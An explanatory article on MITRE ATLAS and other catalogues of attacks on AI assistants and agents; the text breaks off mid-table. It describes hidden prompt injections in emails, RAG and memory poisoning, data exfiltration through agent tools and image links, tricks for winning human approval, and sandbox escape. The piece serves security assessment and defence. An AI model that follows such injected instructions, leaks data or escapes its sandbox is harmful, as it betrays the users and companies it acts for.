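# Assessing the security of generative and agentic AI with open-source attack catalogues

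## The original MITRE catalogue and its transfer to AI

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do to computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, first published it in 2015. Security teams use it to plan practice attacks, find gaps in their defences and describe incidents in common terms. Since 2020, several open projects have copied its structure to catalogue attacks on AI systems, including those that read mail, search files and act on a person's behalf.

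### Models, agents and prompt injection

A generative AI model produces content such as text or images in response to an input, the prompt. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, work mainly on text. A model by itself can only generate output. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools, often over many steps. The software around the model supplies a list of tools, such as a mailbox or a database search. The model's output names a tool and the details of a request, and the software then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next step.

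A company might give each employee an assistant of this kind, which reads the employee's email, searches the company's internal documents, remembers past sessions and sends messages in the employee's name. It has the employee's access rights, so it can open whatever the employee can. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real product much like this assistant. In *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, Zenity Labs describes an attack on Copilot in which a user asks for a supplier's bank details and gets the attacker's instead, with a reference to a reputable-looking file. The attacker needs no access to any account in the company.

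Attacks of this sort rely on prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the body of an email all arrive as text in the same prompt, and models have no built-in way to tell data from instructions (Open Source Security Foundation [OpenSSF], 2026). In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email or a shared document. Direct injection requires access to the assistant's input box, which only employees and people who have taken over an employee's account will have. For indirect injection, an outsider needs only an employee's email address.

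Suppose an outsider sends a company an email with a paragraph in white type on a white background, instructing the reader to find the company's current contract prices and send them to an outside address. An employee sees an ordinary sales letter and asks the company's AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant also reads the hidden paragraph. If the injection works, the assistant searches the company's documents and then sends a message, both of which the company built it to do. In the introduction to the *AI Agents Attack Matrix* (2024), the GitHub user mbrg calls such content "promptware" and notes that it usually runs an agent's tools where malware would run code.

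Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. A tool's owner runs a small program, an MCP server, that gives the agent a list of tools and a description of each. According to SoftwareSeni's *MCP Server Security*, a guide on a company blog, the AI company Anthropic launched the standard in November 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it the following spring, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. MCP saves developers from writing a separate connection for every tool, but it also gives attackers another place to put instructions, because the model reads the tool descriptions.

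### How ATT&CK works

ATT&CK came out of a series of exercises on a part of MITRE's corporate network that had been heavily monitored for research since 2010. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them. Both needed a list of real attacker behaviour, the first to write its scenarios and the second to measure how much of that behaviour it detected. MITRE drew up a first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the catalogue's design.

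The catalogue describes attacks mainly in terms of tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant of the method. A procedure is a specific instance of an attacker using the method against a particular system. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses the common example of password theft. The tactic is Credential Access. The technique is to dump credentials from the operating system, and one sub-technique is to take them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure would be an attacker's use of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and copy the passwords. This procedure belongs under three entries (PowerShell, Process Injection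 and LSASS Memory), so a procedure is more than a very narrow sub-technique.

The ATT&CK matrix is a table with a column for each tactic, or attacker's goal. Each column lists the techniques that serve that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. A technique can appear in several columns. For example, process injection, which runs hostile code inside a legitimate program, both hides the code and can give it higher privileges. Attackers don't necessarily follow the columns in order, because their goals change during an operation, and few intrusions include every tactic.

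An ordinary bank break-in might map onto the matrix like this. A dash means the step belongs to the technique as a whole.

| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips database commands into a badly written web form (SQL injection) | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application | – |
| Runs `ipconfig`, a standard Windows command, to learn about the network | Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery | – |
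| Schedules a job that keeps restarting the attacker's program | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job | Scheduled Task |
| Copies passwords from the memory of the login process | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping | LSASS Memory |
| Logs in to the accounts database and changes a balance | Impact | Data Manipulation | Stored Data Manipulation |

This layout shows five points at which the bank could notice or stop the attack. MITRE also links techniques to mitigations, which are defensive measures such as network segmentation or regular backups. Each mitigation in ATT&CK is a class of measure rather than a vendor's product. Some techniques have no mitigations. Process injection is hard to prevent because legitimate software also uses it.

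MITRE draws the catalogue's entries mainly from public reports of real incidents. According to Strom and colleagues, this keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use. MITRE's editors also accept behaviour they know of from non-public reports, provided that public sources show the technique exists, and behaviour that attackers probably use but victims seldom disclose. They accept published research by red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's consent or for research) even when nobody has yet seen a criminal or a spy use the method. In that case, the editors weigh how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it, since attackers have often picked up published methods.

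An entry in ATT&CK is therefore good evidence that attackers use a method or may soon do so, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that attackers do not use it. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of known incidents never become public, and that there are fewer reports on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows.

The number of entries also reflects editorial choices. Process injection has its own entry because many groups use it, in several variants that differ from related methods. MITRE includes SQL injection, one of the most common flaws on the web, under Exploit Public-Facing Application because defenders detect and prevent its many forms in much the same way. The number of techniques is therefore of little use for estimating how often attacks happen.

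Even with that caution, the catalogue has grown substantially. The first public release had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise matrix in version 20, of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. This matrix covers company networks and cloud services, and smaller ones cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. Tactics represent attackers' goals, which change more slowly than their techniques. MITRE added the Impact tactic in 2019, after ransomware and disk wiping had shown that many attackers wanted to do more than steal information.

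### The AI catalogues

On 22 October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the first transfer of ATT&CK's format to machine learning (ML), with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch (Microsoft, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, 2020). In spring 2021 the partners released a second version, renamed MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, they wanted a stronger name that more people would adopt. In November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced an extension of ATLAS to generative AI. On 3 October 2024 the security company Zenity (2024) launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue of attacks on assistants and agents that act for their users, which has since become the AI Agents Attack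 Matrix. SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on systems that use MCP, was public by 2 September 2025, the date of a *SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025), and had a special interest group within OpenSSF by the end of that year. Its maintainers had renamed it SAF-MCP by mid-2026.

The matrix copied ATT&CK's format largely because security analysts already knew it, and Microsoft wanted to spare them from learning a new one. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and Microsoft sells security products, but the survey covered the people the matrix had to reach. Microsoft had also found that attackers combine familiar methods, such as phishing, with methods specific to machine learning, so an analyst who looked only at the model would miss part of the attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with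 CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) likewise argues that traditional security models remain essential for current systems but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

For agents, another reason to list behaviour was that attackers can change it less easily than the wording of a prompt. In Zenity Labs' *TTPs.ai for GenAI-Targeted Attacks*, Michael Bargury's team reports that when Zenity's researchers showed their attacks on Copilot, Microsoft first blocked the particular prompts they had used. Other prompts that did the same job were easy to find. Early antivirus software had the same problem with its lists of known malicious files. An attacker can reword the hidden paragraph in the sales letter without limit, but the assistant still has to search for the prices and send them somewhere, and a defender can watch for those actions.

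The AI catalogues loosened ATT&CK's rule that entries must be based on observed attacker behaviour. Zenity Labs says its matrix documents security research instead, arguing that companies are adopting AI too fast to wait for incidents. ATLAS accepts realistic red-team demonstrations as well as real attacks. Zenity's argument for not waiting is reasonable, but it means that an entry in these catalogues may show only that researchers made an attack work.

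### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

All of these catalogues treat the AI system as the target or as the attacker's way in. Attackers also use AI as a tool against ordinary networks, and reports on "AI attacks" often don't distinguish the two. For example, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to an accounts clerk is attacking the clerk, while one whose email contains instructions for the clerk's AI assistant is attacking an AI system, even if they wrote the email without AI.

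ATT&CK now records attackers who use AI. Version 20 lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its campaigns and adds both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, so the catalogue's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of attack an entry describes. Anthropic has mapped the activity of malicious users of its own models onto ATT&CK. It gave one espionage campaign, which it disrupted in November 2025, its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk actors. They differed in using an AI agent that chained the stages of the attack together. This finding concerns attackers who use AI, but it is also a reason not to judge the danger of any attack by the number of techniques in it.

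### From an entry to an assessment

A catalogue entry shows that an attack is possible. Anyone assessing a particular system still has to find out whether the attack applies to it, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

Zenity worked with MITRE to add agent techniques to ATLAS, including Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. In this technique, the attacker gets an agent to use a tool that can write or send, with the stolen data inside the request. The technique applies to the company's assistant because it sends messages. Limiting the assistant to reading and searching would close this route, though others might remain.

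Likelihood is harder to estimate. It depends on who can put text in front of the assistant (here, anyone who knows an employee's email address), how often an injection succeeds against the model in use, and whether an employee has to approve each message before it goes out. The harm depends on what the employee can open, so the same hidden paragraph could do far more damage in the finance director's mailbox than in a new trainee's.

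The assessment can't start without a threat model, which states who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they want. Zenity Labs use three: a malicious or curious insider, a malicious outsider, and a "confused AI doing the wrong thing", which involves no attacker. An insider can already talk to the company's assistant and may use it to find documents that nobody meant to share so widely. An outsider has to reach it through content it reads. A confused assistant might send the right file to the wrong customer. OpenSSF's *SAF-MCP* also advises users to map its techniques to their own deployment and set priorities by their own threat model.

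Strom and colleagues warned early on against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Their example was `ipconfig`, the harmless command from the bank break-in. The catalogue includes it because attackers use it, but technicians also use it constantly, so an alarm at every use would overwhelm the security team. They suggest that it may be enough to keep a record that analysts can consult later. The problem is worse for the company, because its assistant searches documents and sends messages hundreds of times a day as part of its job. The theft of the contract prices would add just one search and one message to that activity.

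## How the AI catalogues are structured and what they admit

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file that people and programs can read. Release 2026.07 of the file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. It also contains case studies, each describing a particular attack and listing the techniques in it. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release.

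ATLAS has grown fast. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE. Much of the growth came from Secure AI, a project in which 16 organisations, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to propose entries. An assessment based on ATLAS should therefore record the release number, since the number of techniques had risen to 101 by July 2026.

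### A technique record, field by field

Active Scanning is a technique in which an attacker probes a victim's systems to learn what to attack. These are the main fields of its record in the data file:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0006 |
| Name | Active Scanning |
| Description | Several paragraphs on how attackers probe a system and what they learn |
| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI, Enterprise |
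| ATT&CK link | T1595 |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 |
| References | None |

In an identifier such as AML.T0020, AML stands for adversarial machine learning and T for technique. A sub-technique adds three digits, as in AML.T0008.004. Tactics use TA in place of T, mitigations use M and case studies use CS. Identifiers are safer to record than names, because MITRE sometimes renames an entry. For example, AML.T0020 is now called Training Data Poisoning, but another record still links to it under the old name, Poison Training Data.

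The description of Active Scanning covers ordinary methods, such as looking for open ports on a network, and one specific to agents, in which an attacker emails a company's service addresses and studies the replies for signs that an AI agent manages the inbox. An outsider might do this before sending the sales letter with the hidden paragraph.

The platforms field shows which kinds of system a technique applies to. Predictive AI covers models that classify or forecast, such as malware detectors. Generative AI and Agentic AI cover the models and agents described earlier, and Enterprise covers the ordinary computers and accounts around them. The company with the AI assistant can use this field to shorten its list by setting aside techniques that apply only to predictive AI, such as altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it. It should keep those marked only Enterprise, such as Valid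 Accounts (the use of stolen passwords or keys), because an attacker who logs in as an employee can ask the assistant for the contract prices.

The ATT&CK link connects the entry to the closest one in the older catalogue. As CyberDefenders note, this lets a security team connect the ordinary part of an intrusion to the part aimed at the model. The match can be loose. MITRE links the ATLAS entry for AI Service Proxies, which are services that resell access to AI models and so help hide who is using them, to the same ATT&CK entry as Serverless, which covers renting a particular kind of cloud infrastructure. A team that can detect Serverless hasn't necessarily addressed AI Service Proxies.

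The modification dates can also be misleading. Dozens of records have the same date as Active Scanning, probably because MITRE changed them all at once, so the date doesn't show that anyone reviewed the evidence again. At least one date seems to be wrong, because the record for a mitigation called Generative AI Model Alignment lists 31 July 2025 as its last modification date but cites papers from 2026.

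The empty list of references matters more, because Realized, the highest maturity level, means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident, and the record for Active Scanning doesn't cite one. An assessor who wants evidence has to search the case studies. Some other records do cite sources, such as the one for AI Service Proxies, which lists reports by Anthropic and the security company Sysdig.

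MITRE stores the links between records separately from the records. One link places Active Scanning under the Reconnaissance tactic. Another connects Active Scanning to a mitigation, Segmentation of AI Agent Components, with a note that if a company separates the parts of an agent, an exposed part doesn't reveal the others or give a path to them.

These links to mitigations are a poor measure of protection. In July 2026 MITRE added AI Red Team as a mitigation and linked it to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, including prompt injection. Red teams find weaknesses, but that doesn't block attacks until someone fixes them.

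### The 16 tactics

The table lists the tactics in the order of the ATLAS matrix. The last column gives the identifier of the matching ATT&CK tactic.

| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Techniques | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack | 8 | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | 10 | TA0042 |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system | 7 | TA0001 |
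| AI Model Access | Gain some way to use or inspect the model | 4 | None |
| Execution | Run malicious code through AI files or software | 6 | TA0002 |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | 9 | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software | 15 | TA0005 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 | TA0006 |
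| Discovery | Learn about the AI environment from inside | 9 | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the AI environment | 3 | TA0008 |
| Collection | Gather AI files and other useful data | 4 | TA0009 |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack and fit it to the target model | 6 | None |
| Command and Control | Communicate with AI systems already under control | 4 | TA0011 |
| Exfiltration | Steal the data | 6 | TA0010 |
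| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy AI systems and data | 9 | TA0040 |

The numbers add up to 111 because eight of the 101 techniques serve more than one goal.

AI Model Access has no counterpart in ATT&CK because what an attacker can do to a model depends heavily on how they reach it. They might have a full copy of the model, query it over the internet, or reach it only through a product built on it, as the outsider who emails the company does.

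AI Attack Staging covers preparation, much of which the victim can't see. One of its techniques, Verify Attack, is to test the attack beforehand on a copy of the model or through its public interface. Because many products run on the same few models and share their weaknesses, the outsider could buy access to the same model, test fifty versions of the hidden paragraph on it and email the company only the one that worked best. The failed attempts would not appear in the company's logs.

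CyberDefenders' claim that these two tactics matter most for defending AI is doubtful for agents. The two tactics hold only 10 of the 101 techniques. Prompt injection belongs to Execution, and sending stolen data out through an agent's own tools belongs to Exfiltration. An assessor who concentrated on the two new tactics would miss most of the attack on the company's assistant.

MITRE kept ATT&CK's names for the other 14 tactics but rewrote many of their definitions for AI, and some techniques fit the new definitions badly. For example, ATLAS defines Execution as running malicious code, but a prompt injection may be a sentence of plain English. The two catalogues can also diverge. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A team that reports results by tactic across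 both catalogues has to decide by hand where to put the affected techniques.

### What the maturity levels mean

MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025 and defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. There are three levels:

| Level | Evidence | Example from ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked "in a research or academic setting" | Finding out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model |
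| Demonstrated | The technique has been effective "in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system" | Changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it misbehaves on chosen topics |
| Realized | A threat actor has used the technique "in a real-world incident" targeting an AI-enabled system | Planting a malicious tool for other people's agents to use |

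Each level supports a different conclusion. A laboratory result shows that an attack can work, though perhaps with access to the model that few attackers would have. A red-team exercise shows that it can work on a system close to a finished product, at least for skilled people with plenty of time. An incident shows that someone outside research thought the attack was worth trying.

The levels don't measure how difficult an attack is. ATLAS gives the grade Feasible to searching journals and conference papers for clues about a company's AI, although anyone with access to a library can do it. It gives the same grade to running up a victim's bill by sending an AI service huge numbers of simple queries. A low grade can mean only that nobody has published an account of an attacker or a red team using the technique.

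A higher level also does not always mean a more reliable attack. MITRE's definitions of Feasible and Demonstrated require the technique to have worked, whereas Realized requires only that a threat actor used it in an incident. None of the definitions covers how often the attack succeeds.

A broad technique's grade can also mislead readers about its sub-techniques. Exfiltration via AI Inference API, which means stealing information by querying a model, is graded Realized. Of its three sub-techniques, only copying the model has that grade. The other two, which reveal something about the training data, are graded Feasible. A hospital worried about patient records in its training data would need those two grades rather than the overall one.

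ATLAS also gives each technique a single grade for all its platforms. Active Scanning is graded Realized and applies to four kinds of system, but the record doesn't show whether the incident behind the grade involved an agent. For the company with the assistant, a red team's success against a similar assistant may be more relevant than a real attack on a malware detector, even though ATLAS treats the real attack as stronger evidence.

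### The other catalogues

Five other frameworks cover some of the same ground:

| Framework | What it covers | How it arranges its contents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agents Attack Matrix | Assistants and agents that act for their users | Separate files for tactics, techniques, procedures, entities, platforms and mitigations |
| SAF-MCP | Systems that use MCP | Techniques grouped by tactic |
| AAISAF | Security assessments of AI systems | 10 tactics and 87 assessment techniques, with checklists |
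| AATMF | Attacks on AI models and agents, including attacks through images and sound | Tactics, techniques and procedures, with risk scores |
| Cisco's framework | Attacks on AI systems, and harmful content | Attack methods alongside kinds of harmful content |

The AI Agents Attack Matrix gives each procedure its own file, whereas ATLAS puts concrete instances of a technique in its case studies. Separate files suit a red team, which needs to know what somebody did to a particular product before it can try the same thing. But procedures go out of date sooner than techniques, because a vendor can block one procedure without blocking the whole technique.

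AATMF also works at the level of procedures. One of its tactics, Multimodal & Cross-Channel Attacks, has 17 techniques and 147 procedures, according to SnailSploit's *Volume III*. AATMF also gives techniques a risk score, a judgement of how dangerous they are. A maturity level in ATLAS describes the evidence for a technique, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. An attack that exists only in a laboratory could still have a high risk score.

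The basic unit in AAISAF is an assessment technique, which is something for an assessor to check. AAISAF's total of 87 therefore means something different from ATLAS's 101, and a company that has completed all 87 checks hasn't necessarily stopped 87 attacks.

Cisco's framework also covers harmful content, which can occur without a break-in and sometimes without an attacker. If the company's assistant wrote an abusive reply to a customer, the framework would count it as a failure even if nobody had stolen anything. If a company combined both kinds of failure in one score, the score could improve because the assistant had become more polite, even though the contract prices were as easy to steal as before.

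Who runs a catalogue also matters. Zenity and Cisco both sell AI security products, and a longer list of threats helps sell them. That doesn't make their entries wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence for each. SAF-MCP is an OpenSSF project, so it doesn't depend on one vendor. ATLAS doesn't either, though security vendors are among the companies that help write it.

A catalogue is open source only if its licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so one that is free to read may not be open source. Zenity released its matrix as open source. CyberDefenders describe ATLAS as open and free to use, and MITRE keeps the data in a public GitHub repository. However, Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data*, an entry in an index of software projects, lists the licence only as "other", and MITRE reserves all rights on its web page of updates. This doesn't affect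 a security team that consults ATLAS for its own work, but a company that wants to build the entries into a product should read the licence first.

MITRE's *ATLAS* page on GitHub also offers the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, and a web application called Navigator for annotating the matrix. The company could use Navigator to record which techniques it has tested, when, and with what result. MITRE also supplies a knowledge graph, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as an interactive way to search the catalogue. It helps answer questions that span the matrix, such as which mitigations apply to several techniques.

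### Whether to wait for observed attacks

ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations", mostly lists methods that attackers have already used, while the AI Agents Attack Matrix records security research first.

The main reason to wait for an observed attack before adding a technique is that defenders have limited time. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix already has more than 700 techniques and sub-techniques, and each new entry gives thousands of security teams something else to consider. An observed attack shows that the method was useful to someone with a real target. Researchers, however, may prefer a clever attack to a dull one that criminals would find more profitable, and those at security companies may prefer one that their employer's product can stop. A demonstration may also depend on a flaw that the vendor fixes within weeks.

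Before the company switches its assistant on, however, it has to decide whether the assistant may send messages. A catalogue that will list the attack only after other companies have lost their data gives it little help with that decision.

The disagreement is largely about how to interpret a lack of reported attacks. It would be reassuring if companies would notice attacks on their agents and disclose them. CyberDefenders says that most security teams don't log queries to their models or audit their agents' prompts and tool calls. It gives no figures and sells training, so its claim is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But if a company did lack such logs, nobody would notice the theft of the contract prices, and it would never reach a catalogue of observed attacks. The case for admitting research is therefore stronger for agents than for Windows networks, where defenders have had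 decades to learn what to record.

ATLAS has always fallen somewhere between the two rules. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2022) described the catalogue as based on real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and what academic research had shown to be possible. A more recent description in a directory of public-interest technology, Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, mentions only observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. In practice, MITRE still accepts academic results, which the Feasible level is meant to cover.

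The maturity levels partly settle the dispute, because they let a catalogue include research without presenting it as proof of real attacks. MITRE introduced them in the same release as the first agent techniques from its work with Zenity. Zenity counts 14 of these techniques and sub-techniques, which draw on its own research and other published work. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, so a team that trusts only observed attacks can hide everything below Realized, and a team planning a red-team exercise can still see the whole list.

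Hiding the lower levels is risky if a team treats the levels as a ranking of what to test. For example, ATLAS grades Agentic Resource Consumption, a sub-technique in which an attacker gets an agent to waste its owner's money, as Feasible. One of the catalogue's examples is an instruction to translate a paragraph into 50 languages. An outsider could hide that instruction in a sales letter as easily as the one about contract prices. The company could find out in an afternoon whether its assistant would obey, but it wouldn't see the entry with the filter set to Realized.

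## What the catalogues list for each capability of an agent

ATLAS arranges techniques by the attacker's goal, so the entries relevant to one agent ability, such as sending messages, are spread across several columns of the matrix. A company deciding what its assistant may do needs them grouped by ability. The table groups the main agent entries in the July 2026 release this way and gives MITRE's maturity level for each. A name after a colon is a sub-technique.

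| Capability | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | – | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; Drive-by Compromise; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Clickbait | – |
| Searching private documents | – | Data from AI Services; RAG Poisoning | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| Keeping memory | – | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory; AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread | – |
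| Calling tools | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AI Agent Tool Invocation | – |
| Holding credentials | – | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting; AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | – |
| Running code | – | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Escape to Host; Machine Compromise: Local AI Agent | – |
| Loading third-party tools and settings | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools; AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation; AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions; Modify AI Agent Configuration | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response |
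| Working with other agents | – | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | – |

The company's assistant already has the first four capabilities. The others matter if the company extends it.

### Reading outside content

Any text that an agent reads can carry an injection. The delivery technique depends on where the attacker puts the text. Hiding a paragraph in an email, a shared document or a support ticket is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, while hiding it on the attacker's own website is Drive-by Compromise. Images can also carry an injection, because many systems convert scanned invoices and screenshots to text before the model reads them. In every case, once the model follows the injected text, the technique is LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect.

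MITRE grades LLM Prompt Injection overall as "Realized", but it grades the indirect variant, which an outsider would use by email, as only "Demonstrated".

AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages built to make an agent click a button, copy code or open another page. Zenity, which contributed to the entry, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page, follows instructions hidden in its metadata, downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. Zenity calls this a class of attack that traditional security models lack. Deceptive web pages are old, though, and ATLAS links Drive-by Compromise to an ATT&CK entry. The difference is that the agent visiting the page may have permission to run a company's internal tools.

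One mitigation, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, blocks tools or asks the user to confirm their use once outside text has entered the prompt. It suits an agent that seldom reads such text, but the company's assistant reads email all day, so a strict version would disable it for most of its work. Attackers can also get around a version that checks only the current exchange. In Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, which MITRE grades Demonstrated, the hidden text tells the model to wait until the user's next request. To prevent this, the restriction would have to last as long as the email stays in the conversation.

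### Searching private documents

Many assistants find documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. This exposes the company to attackers, who may get documents out of the store or put one in.

In Data from AI Services, an attacker who controls the assistant can ask it in plain language for information such as contract prices, without knowing which folder holds them. In RAG Poisoning, the attacker plants a document written to come up whenever somebody asks a particular question, which fits the attack on Copilot that replaced a supplier's bank details. A related technique, False RAG Entry Injection, is harder to clean up. The attacker makes part of an ordinary document imitate a separate search result, with a made-up title, author and date. Nobody can delete the false document directly,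 because it exists only as text inside another one.

MITRE recommends that an agent acting for a user never have permissions that the user lacks. This matters because some companies give agents access to sources that their users can't open directly. But the restriction doesn't protect documents that the user is allowed to read. For example, if sales staff can open contract prices, an assistant acting for them can too, even when it is following a stranger's instructions.

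### Keeping memory

Without memory, an injection usually loses its effect when the conversation ends. Assistants with memory save notes about their users, typically when someone asks them in conversation to remember a preference. An attacker can make the same request through an email. The sub-technique Memory covers notes that carry over into later sessions, and Thread covers instructions that last for the rest of one conversation.

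A Thread attack can have lasting effects because a conversation can run for weeks. MITRE notes that in a shared channel such as Slack, one person's malicious message can change how the agent treats everyone else.

Memory Hardening is a set of controls on what an agent saves. The company would record the source of each note, limit how often the assistant can add one, and keep earlier versions that it could restore. MITRE links this mitigation to Memory but not to Thread. The mitigation also works only if somebody notices the bad note. A saved instruction to send secrets to a stranger would stand out, but a note that a supplier has changed its bank details looks like something an assistant ought to remember. The recorded source would help by showing that the note came from an outside email rather than from the employee.

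### Calling tools

AI Agent Tool Invocation is the general technique of getting an agent to use its tools for the attacker. It appears under three tactics (Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement), because a tool can carry out an action, give the attacker rights they lacked, or reach another system. Two narrower techniques have separate entries. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation sends data out, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation deletes data.

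The grades for these entries are inconsistent. MITRE grades both specific techniques Realized but the general one, tool invocation, only Demonstrated, even though destroying data through an agent's tool requires invoking that tool. An assessor should therefore check related entries before concluding from a lower grade that an attack is still confined to research.

The Realized grade for exfiltration also needs care, because the entry covers both injections that make the agent misuse a legitimate tool and tools that are themselves malicious. An incident with a malicious tool would be enough for the grade but would be little evidence of the danger from email.

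Zenity's description of the technique for ATLAS includes sending data out by email, creating or editing documents, updating customer records and generating images or videos. In LLM Response Rendering, graded Demonstrated, the attacker needs no sending tool. The model's answer includes a link to a picture on the attacker's server, with the stolen data written into the link. The employee's chat window sends the data to that server when it automatically fetches the picture. An assistant that could only read and search would still be vulnerable unless its chat window blocked outside images.

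The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. MITRE acknowledges that approvals cost time and suggests matching them to the consequences, with little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers for the gravest ones. Approval also has weaknesses that an attacker can use:

- An attacker can flood reviewers with requests, a variant of Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (Feasible).
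- Some agents can open an installed app through a special link, which may skip the usual confirmation.
- A misleading request can win approval. In one demonstration, the agent asked before running a command, but the web address in the command looked like that of a trusted site.

### Holding credentials

Agents need passwords or digital keys to use other services. MITRE classifies the theft of these credentials by where the attacker finds them. Credentials from AI Agent Configuration covers keys in the agent's own settings, where developers often leave them for convenience even though safer storage exists. RAG Credential Harvesting covers passwords in internal documents that the search system has indexed. AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting covers credentials the agent can reach through its tools, for example in Slack messages, code repositories or personal notes.

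The company can be exposed to the last two even if it gives its assistant no credentials. For example, if an employee once emailed a colleague the password for the accounts system, the assistant can access that password.

Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recommends giving every agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly and work only for the task at hand. Stolen credentials then soon become useless. But an attacker who controls the agent may be able to use its credentials through the agent, without stealing them. Such credentials limit how long this attack can last and how far it can reach, but they don't prevent it.

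The Web Session Cookie entry in ATLAS covers the use of a stolen browser login to enter AI services, including agent control panels. MITRE lists its platform as Predictive AI only, which is probably an error, so companies that filter ATLAS by platform could overlook it.

### Running code

Some agents write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet or fix software. An attacker who controls such an agent isn't limited to a fixed list of tools. The technique Command and Scripting Interpreter covers running commands on the machine. Local AI Agent, a sub-technique of Machine Compromise, covers taking over the whole computer through an agent that has broad permissions on it.

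Developers usually confine such an agent to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and networks. MITRE includes this under Segmentation of AI Agent Components and advises rebuilding the sandbox from a clean copy before each run to remove anything an attacker left behind.

Escape to Host is the technique of escaping the sandbox. It can require a flaw in the sandbox software, but MITRE also describes a simpler way, which is to change the agent's settings so that its commands run directly on the computer. The settings must therefore be stored where neither the agent nor its tools can change them, and this is worth testing separately from the strength of the sandbox.

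### Loading third-party tools and settings

Companies often connect agents to tools that strangers wrote. AI Agent Tool Poisoning covers tools that do something other than what they appear to do. In July 2026 MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques, according to where the attacker hides the malicious part:

| Sub-technique | Where the malicious part is | Example |
|---|---|---|
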